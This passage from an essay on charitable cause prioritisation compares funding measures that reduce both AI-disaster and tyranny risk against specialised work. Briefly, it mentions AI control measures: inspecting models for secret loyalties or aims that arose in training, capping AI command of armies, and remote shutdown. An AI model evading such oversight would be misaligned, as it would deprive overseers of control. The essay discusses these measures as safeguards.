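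Some measures could reduce both dangers. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence against AI risks. Clare's list of ways to prevent permanent tyranny includes rules for advanced AI, stronger democratic institutions, and technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better computer security.

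A joint measure usually does less against each danger than specialised work does. The table shows when a joint measure does more good than either kind of specialised work, assuming that a million dollars of AI work reduces the chance of an AI disaster by the same amount as a million dollars of political work reduces the chance of a tyranny.

| Effect of the joint measure on each danger, compared with specialised work | The joint measure is best if the tyranny is |
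|---|---|
| 60% | between 0.67 and 1.5 times as bad as the AI disaster |
| 80% | between 0.25 and 4 times as bad |
| 90% | between 0.11 and 9 times as bad |

Suppose reasonable people disagree about the relative size of the two risks by up to a factor of five in either direction. For a measure that reduces both risks to beat specialised work on either one under all their views, it must be more than about 83 per cent as effective against each risk as the work specialised in that risk, and few measures are likely to be.

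An even split is much easier to beat. If returns don't diminish, spending half a million dollars on each kind of specialised work has 50 per cent of the effect on each danger that the full million would have. Any joint measure that achieves more than 50 per cent on both is therefore better than the split, however bad each danger is. A donor who planned to divide the money because the dangers seemed incomparable should look for such a measure first.

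Davidson and colleagues propose inspecting AI models for secret loyalties as a safeguard against coups. This is promising because similar techniques might also reveal an aim that arose by accident in training. Limiting how much of an army a single AI system can control would also hinder both a plotter and a misaligned AI.

Other measures described in broad terms mostly help against only one of the two kinds of risk. Independent courts can stop a president from ignoring an election, but they have little power over an AI that nobody controls. Backup power supplies help a city survive a cyber-attack but do little to remove a dictator.

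A measure can also reduce one danger and increase the other. Clare discusses monitoring advanced AI projects and adding technology that could shut them down remotely. That might stop a dangerous system, but whoever controlled the shutdown technology would gain power over everyone who depended on AI. Even defensive tools have this problem, since better computer security could protect a totalitarian state's AI project from other countries' attempts to disrupt it. In such cases the donor has to weigh the two dangers after all, or pay for specialised work that does not make the other danger worse.

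### Does the objection justify staying with a familiar cause?

The "apples and oranges" objection is a good reason to distrust an exact ranking, such as a list that puts AI first and extremism fourth. But it doesn't justify indifference, since grants that are hard to compare aren't necessarily equally good. A donor who can't rank them has good reason to keep looking for evidence, because a large enough difference in cost or effectiveness could still make one the better choice.

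The objection doesn't favour familiar causes either. For someone who has always given to a local charity that works against extremism, switching to AI research is just as acceptable as staying if the two can't be compared and neither is better. And if another charity does the same work against extremism much better, the donor should move the money there, since these charities' work can be compared directly. Donors are strongly drawn to familiar causes. According to 80,000 Hours, only 5 per cent of charitable donations in the United States go to international issues.

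Familiarity is a better reason to keep working on a cause when it comes with skill. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the typical person. A youth worker who has spent ten years talking recruits out of violent groups could easily do more good by continuing than by retraining as a mediocre AI researcher. Donors can move their money to another cause without giving up this kind of expertise.
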